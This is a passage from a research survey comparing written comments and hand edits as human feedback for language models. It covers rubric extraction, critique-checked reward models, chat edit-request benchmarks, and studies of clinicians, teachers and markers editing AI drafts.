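| Trained commenter and editor | 87.0 | 62.8 |
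| The same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Editor trained without comments or reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained commenter, original model edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| Original model comments and edits | 84.6 | 64.6 |

The third and fourth rows come close to comparing comments and edits together with edits alone, because the two editors learned from the same edits. Comments helped on difficult prompts but made results worse on easy ones. Each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.9-point advantage there is uncertain.

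The Arena Hard score rose to 92.7 with 8 first answers, 16 useful comments on each and a better model to pick the winner. People saw a smaller benefit, judging 16 of 44 answers from the full system better than the original, 7 worse and 21 about the same. If the system had no advantage, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. Training Nemotron on the system's answers raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4 without any commenting or editing during use, so training can preserve part of the gain.

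### Comments as written rules

Most of these methods need hundreds or thousands of corrections and the ability to retrain the model. A written rule can be useful after a few corrections, works with any model that follows instructions, and lets the expert check what the system has learned.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned the HelpSteer3 comments into yes-or-no principles, such as whether a program includes explanatory notes. A language model extracted about 1.2 million principles and had to quote the words in the comment that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if everyone else who commented on the answer had made a similar point, which left about 100,000. Human checkers agreed with 88.9% of a sample. Judging models trained on these principles did better than models trained on ordinary preferences from the same data. But the filter would discard a problem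 that only one expert had noticed, even though that comment may be the most valuable one.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover an expert's whole set of criteria from comments attached to particular passages. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the comments and drafts a rubric, a list of criteria. Each criterion says when it applies, what to comment on, how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples.
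2. Using the rubric, a model predicts the comment for each passage and records which criteria it used.
3. Another model compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any difference.
4. A model revises the criteria that led to poor predictions, and the cycle repeats ten times.

For the trial table, a first draft might include the criterion "check the units". If the model then criticised a column of percentages, the next draft could limit the criterion to doses.

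Across nine tasks, the average score for predicting comments on new documents rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft of a rubric and 4.93 with the refined version. With the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric, the model averaged 3.97. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a rubric, and refining it added little.

The average also combines very different results from real and artificial comments. In the two tasks with real comments, the refined rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. In six specialist fields, where a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, the average score rose from 1.41 to 4.15. A rubric is easier to recover from comments that were based on one, whereas a real expert may apply criteria inconsistently or have reasons that no general rule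 captures.

Yoshida and colleagues also used the rubrics to revise poor documents in the six specialist fields. After three rounds of revision, documents met 3.41 more of the reference criteria without a rubric, 4.03 more with the first draft of the rubric and 4.30 more with the refined version. In education and cybersecurity, a rubric made almost no difference. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro both generated and judged the comments, so human experts might score them differently.

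### Comments that teach a judge

A human comment can also help train a reward model, which judges another model's outputs during that model's training. Some reward models write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Since there are only two options, a bad critique can easily lead to the right choice, and training then rewards the bad critique as well.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human comments to check the critiques. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turned 12,000 human comments from HelpSteer3 into lists of key points. One component learned to write such lists for new answers, and another learned to compare a critique with a list. If m key points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

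q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the key points for the trial table are the missing dropout column, the units of the doses and the follow-up time in row 7. A critique that mentions the column, gets the units wrong and omits row 7 scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The reward model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the critique's score and λ sets its weight.

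The training data also included 48,000 pairs of answers for which people had only indicated which one they preferred. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human comments | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding the right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training models to imitate the comments was the least effective method, and it made the smaller model worse. The comments were much more useful as a source of criteria for cases without comments. When Li and colleagues stopped using key points for the 48,000 uncommented pairs, Gemma's average fell to 67.4, no better than when no comments were used. Some of the gain may also come from the knowledge of Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the original lists.

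Imitation worked better in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). A strong model stood in for the expert and graded short stories by Qwen3 8B with detailed comments and a score. A copy of Qwen3 8B learned to reproduce these gradings and then served as the judge in training, with the expert providing new gradings at intervals. This achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than training directly on the expert's scores. A judge that had learned only the scores was easier to exploit.

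The two results may differ because Ye and Benton used one consistent expert on one task, while the HelpSteer3 comments came from thousands of people and covered almost every subject. An expert who always corrects the same kind of table is closer to Ye and Benton's setup. But their expert was a model, so the comparison leaves out the time a person would need to write detailed comments.

### Both forms at equal cost

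None of these experiments gave experts a fixed number of hours for comments, edits or both and then compared the trained models. Kreutzer and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback at equal effort but did not train a model on both together. The editing models in HelpSteer3 learned from the same edits with and without comments, but the comparison does not count the extra work of writing the comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* found that comments and rankings together worked better than either alone, but it did not combine comments with hand edits. The small training test on video descriptions compared only single forms of feedback.

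Chen and colleagues reported that writing both a comment and a repair took 27 minutes per program on average, so 100 programs took 45 hours. If the comment and the repair each took half of that time, people could comment on 200 programs, or repair 200, in the same 45 hours. A model would then have to learn twice as much from each program with both for the combination to be as good a use of the time.

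Writing a comment and making an edit probably share some of their time, though, because the expert has to understand the error only once. If understanding it takes 15 of the 27 minutes, and the comment and the repair take 6 minutes each, the 45 hours would cover about 129 programs with one form or 100 with both. A program with both would then need to teach only 29% more to make up the difference. Such an overlap is plausible for comments, since adding reasons took little extra time in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues. Adding an edit may take longer, since correcting a translation took five times as long as marking its errors.

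## What records of real corrections show

Most of the people described so far made corrections because researchers asked them to. Records of ordinary work show what people correct when they need the result themselves. Chat logs contain mainly comments, and records from drafting tools contain mainly hand edits, so the same record rarely includes both.

### What people ask for in chat

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) collects requests for changes from WildChat, a public set of conversations between people and ChatGPT models from April 2023 to July 2025. Its benchmark, EditRecBench, has 12,298 requests, one per user. Users most often asked for changes to code, followed by documents, answers to questions, lists, translations and emails.

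The requests are short, with a median length of 41 to 50 characters depending on the period. About half are for one change and a third are for two. Typical examples are "remove comments" and "no bullet point". These comments are prescriptive, as were nearly all the comments people wrote when repairing plans in the study by He and colleagues.

Kikuta does not report how common each kind of request is, but did look for five general requests that would match the most real ones. They were to make the answer shorter, fix the errors the user had reported in the code, add missing content, simplify the wording, and translate everything into Chinese. Shortening, simplifying and translating affect the whole text, so in theory comments are the better way to request them. But most requests were specific to the artefact. "Make it shorter" matched only 6% of the 1,136 requests in the test set, and all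 five together matched 17%.

Kikuta also tested whether models could predict a request before the user wrote it. Each of eight models read the conversation up to the artefact and made five guesses. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged a guess correct if it covered everything the user went on to ask for. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made at least one correct guess for 47% of requests, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 10%. GPT-6.1 Sol predicted 66% of requests for a single change but only 13% of those for three or more.

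The assistant's success rate also fell from 57% to 18% when the request contained information that was not in the conversation. For example, after the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. The averages imply that about a quarter of requests contained such information. Even a better model could not have guessed this information, so the user had to supply it in some form.

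A correct guess would let the user click instead of type, but a wrong one gives them more to read. Kikuta trained another model to hold back guesses that were unlikely to be right. With one setting, 62% of the suggestions shown for GPT-6.1 Sol included the right request, but users would have seen no suggestions after 72% of the artefacts.

### Whether real comments help

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much models gain from users' spontaneous comments. The comments came from ShareLM, a collection of open datasets of conversations between people and models. One model picked out remarks in which a user repeated a request, pointed out an error or questioned the answer. A second model kept only the comments that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which was just under half. If someone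 asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, for example, the comment did not qualify.

Two models then each revised 1,000 of the criticised answers twice, once with the user's comment and once with only a general instruction to improve the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision dealt with the comment.

| Model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
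| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

The stronger model found most of the faults without the comments and gained less from them. These percentages are approximate because human annotators agreed weakly with the judge (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The measure also favours revisions written with the comment, since a model can follow a comment that is wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 2,000 answers in which they had planted errors. The annotators and the judge agreed well on these answers (0.81). Comments raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen3 8B's from 49% to 81%. In a smaller sample, Qwen3 8B repaired 66% of the answers when the comment identified the problem but not the solution, and 60% when it only marked the answer as wrong. Choi and colleagues' simulated experts also got better results from prescriptive comments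 than from diagnostic ones.

The results were very different when the judge chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the comment. For the real conversations, it preferred the revision Gemini 3 Flash made without the comment in 55% of cases and the one made with it in 33%. Even in the 215 cases where only the revision made with the comment dealt with the fault, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time.

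The researchers then tried to combine the benefits of both kinds of revision. For each planted error that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given the comment, they took the revision made without the comment, which still contained the error, and had the model revise it again, either with or without the comment.

| Second revision with the comment, compared with | Judge preferred it | Judge preferred the other |
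|---|---|---|
| The first uncommented revision | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| A second uncommented revision | 28.9% | 57.3% |

The judge's preference reversed, but the success of the repairs did not. In 123 cases, only the version with the comment had fixed the error, yet the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was favoring better style and layout, which the model gets another chance to improve in a second revision without a comment. When they analyzed the changes, they found that comments led to more corrections of content.

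Models also seem worse at recognising corrections that they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3 8B's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could have fixed the error without the comment, and 72.2% of the time if it could not. An expert who asks a second model to check a revised table should therefore include the original comment. If asked only about general quality, the model could choose a tidier table that still has the incorrect follow-up of 62 weeks in row 7.

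### What people change by hand

An early large record of expert edits comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*. They paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by three models from 2024. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned nearly all of them to seven categories:

| Category | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
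| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specificity and detail, and inconsistent tense | 17% together |

About 74% of the edits replaced text with something of similar length, 18% mainly deleted text and 8% mainly added it. Most were local style fixes.

Clinicians who edited AI-drafted medical notes changed facts more often than terminology or tone. Many clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with the final versions of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in California. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% had changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% to symptoms, 27.3% to medication and 25.9% to diagnoses. For example, a dose of "one pump" of an epilepsy drug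 was changed to 500 mg. Changes of terminology appeared in 11.6% of passages, and changes of tone or certainty in 7.2%.

The figures for style are low partly because Guo and colleagues' scheme had no category for shortening or rearranging, though clinicians often did both, turning paragraphs into lists and moving information to the right section. The researchers also did not check the drafts against recordings of the visits, so they can't say how many of the changed facts were wrong.

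*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) covers messages to students about short written answers, drafted by GPT-4 or, later, DeepSeek-V3. The 117 teachers edited 299 of the 1,349 drafts, mostly shortening them, from an average of 48 words to 41. Some edits added things the model could not have known, such as a warning about possible plagiarism. One teacher translated an English draft into Portuguese. Chat users would ask the model to do this, but the platform only let teachers accept, edit or rewrite a draft, so they made such changes by hand.

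### Typing instead of asking again

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) records how 11 teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, a tool for marking essays, in an economics course with 354 students. For each item on the marking scheme, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a message to the student. The teaching assistant could reverse the judgment with a click, move the highlight, insert and edit the message, or request a new one.

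Across 703 essays, the assistants reversed 11.3% of the judgments. (The paper also gives an average of 2.83 reversals per essay, which would imply only about 8%.) The assistants reversed about 4.6 judgments per essay on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer marking scheme. If so, giving the model a precise rule in advance prevented many individual corrections.

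The assistants inserted 3,141 of the model's messages and 1,348 stock messages from earlier years. They edited 806 of these messages (18%) and asked for a new one only 230 times. One assistant explained that "it's just easier for me to type it in rather than regenerate something". The assistants would also have had to check a regenerated message, and such checking is what made comments tiring in the experiment with paper summaries.

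This is weaker evidence against comments than it may seem, because the button only produced another attempt and the assistants had no way to tell the model what was wrong with the first. When they edited, they often added a hint about where to revise, merged several messages into one, or cut explanation. They could have requested any of these changes in a comment if they had been able to write one, but for a message of a few sentences, typing the change themselves may have been just as quick.

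The trial compared FeedbackWriter with marking by hand. Students whose assistants had the AI's suggestions met about 5 percentage points more of the requirements in their revised essays, as scored by GPT-4o. Marking took about as long either way. The other assistants had no AI drafts to correct, so the trial did not test which form of correction is better.

### What unchanged text means

People leave most of a model's output unchanged. Borchers and colleagues found that teachers sent 77.8% of the model's drafts without editing them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of clinic notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

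People differed widely around these averages. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited at least about two thirds of theirs. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Draft quality can hardly vary that much between users, so part of the difference must come from their habits, standards, specialties and available time. Borchers and colleagues used the text alone to predict which drafts teachers would edit, with only moderate success. Given one edited and one unedited draft picked at random, their best model would correctly identify the edited one about 75% of the time.

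Even experts asked to improve the same text disagree about what needs changing. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave 50 paragraphs to three writers, who averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. The passages they chose to edit overlapped only partly, so one writer might have changed a passage that another left alone.

An unchanged part of an output may be right, unread or not worth fixing. In FeedbackWriter, the assistants moved a highlight only 11 times in 703 essays. They explained in interviews that correcting a highlight served no purpose once they had found the passage they needed. They corrected judgments more often because they used those to calculate marks. A model trained on this log could wrongly learn that its highlights were almost perfect.

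Lu and colleagues' data also give a rough estimate of how many judgments the assistants should have questioned. The researchers had an expert independently make 2,100 judgments to test their essay scorer, which judged essays in the same way as FeedbackWriter. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the scorer's judgments, whereas the assistants reversed 11.3% of FeedbackWriter's. If the expert's rate applies to all the essays, the assistants kept judgments that the expert would have disputed in at least 4% of cases. The expert could be wrong about some of these, and the assistants said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. But the estimate is consistent with the decline in checking that He and colleagues saw among people repairing plans.

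*For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical documentation, notes that omissions are harder to spot than errors because nothing on the page is wrong. In the trial table, an expert might likewise correct every visible number without noticing that the column for dropouts is missing. The log would then contain many local edits and no sign of the structural error.

### Edits that logs miss

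A log also can't record changes that people make elsewhere. If someone copies a program from a chat window into an editor and fixes it there, the chat log won't include the fix. The same can happen in clinics. *For the record* cites a comparison in which most tools required users to copy and paste the draft into the patient's record. If the clinician edits the note after pasting it, the drafting tool's log will contain only the uncorrected version.

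Data on editing can be incomplete even when software is supposed to measure it. In the pilot study of clinic notes, the vendor's measure was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes (12.7%). The median of 9.0% would be misleading if the other notes differed much from these. Chat records also have gaps. EditRecBench includes only requests that led to a new version of the artefact, so it leaves out people who gave up after an unsatisfactory answer.

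### One edit, several possible reasons

Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to". *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians. Some described such wording as legal protection in case a diagnosis turned out to be wrong, so the edit does not necessarily mean that the model had overstated the evidence. Others added detail to a diagnosis because billing rules or insurers required it. Of the 30, 25 mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary reasons for editing, and 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record.

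The reason for an edit determines what the model should do next time. If the draft overstated the evidence, the model should match its wording to what the doctor said. If the hospital wants cautious wording for legal reasons, the model should hedge even when the doctor sounded certain. A short comment could give the reason, but with only the edit, the model has to infer it, as CIPHER did.

A label from a fixed list helps less. Three writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study objected to the same phrase, about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two labelled it a cliché, but one of them shortened it and the other wrote a new image. The third labelled it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. A model could not have inferred from the labels which of these repairs to make.

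### Why success rates in logs can mislead

The records broadly agree with the experiments about what people use each form of correction for. Chat users ask for changes that affect a whole text, and clinicians type in the right dose themselves. People repairing plans and making maps divided the work in much the same way. But the tool also affects the choice, as in the case of the teacher who translated a message by hand.

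People choose the form of correction to suit the error, so a log can make one form look better when the two are equally good. Suppose that comments and hand edits each repair 90% of local errors and 60% of systematic ones. Over 200 corrections, people edit 90 local errors and 10 systematic ones by hand, and use comments for 10 local errors and 90 systematic ones. The edits succeed in 81 + 6 = 87 cases out of 100, and the comments in 9 + 54 = 63. The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the different mix of errors.

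Comparing only corrections of the same kind of error would remove the gap in this example. With real logs, researchers would also have to account for differences in experience between the people who prefer each form. They can't make either adjustment if the log records only the form of each correction and whether it succeeded.
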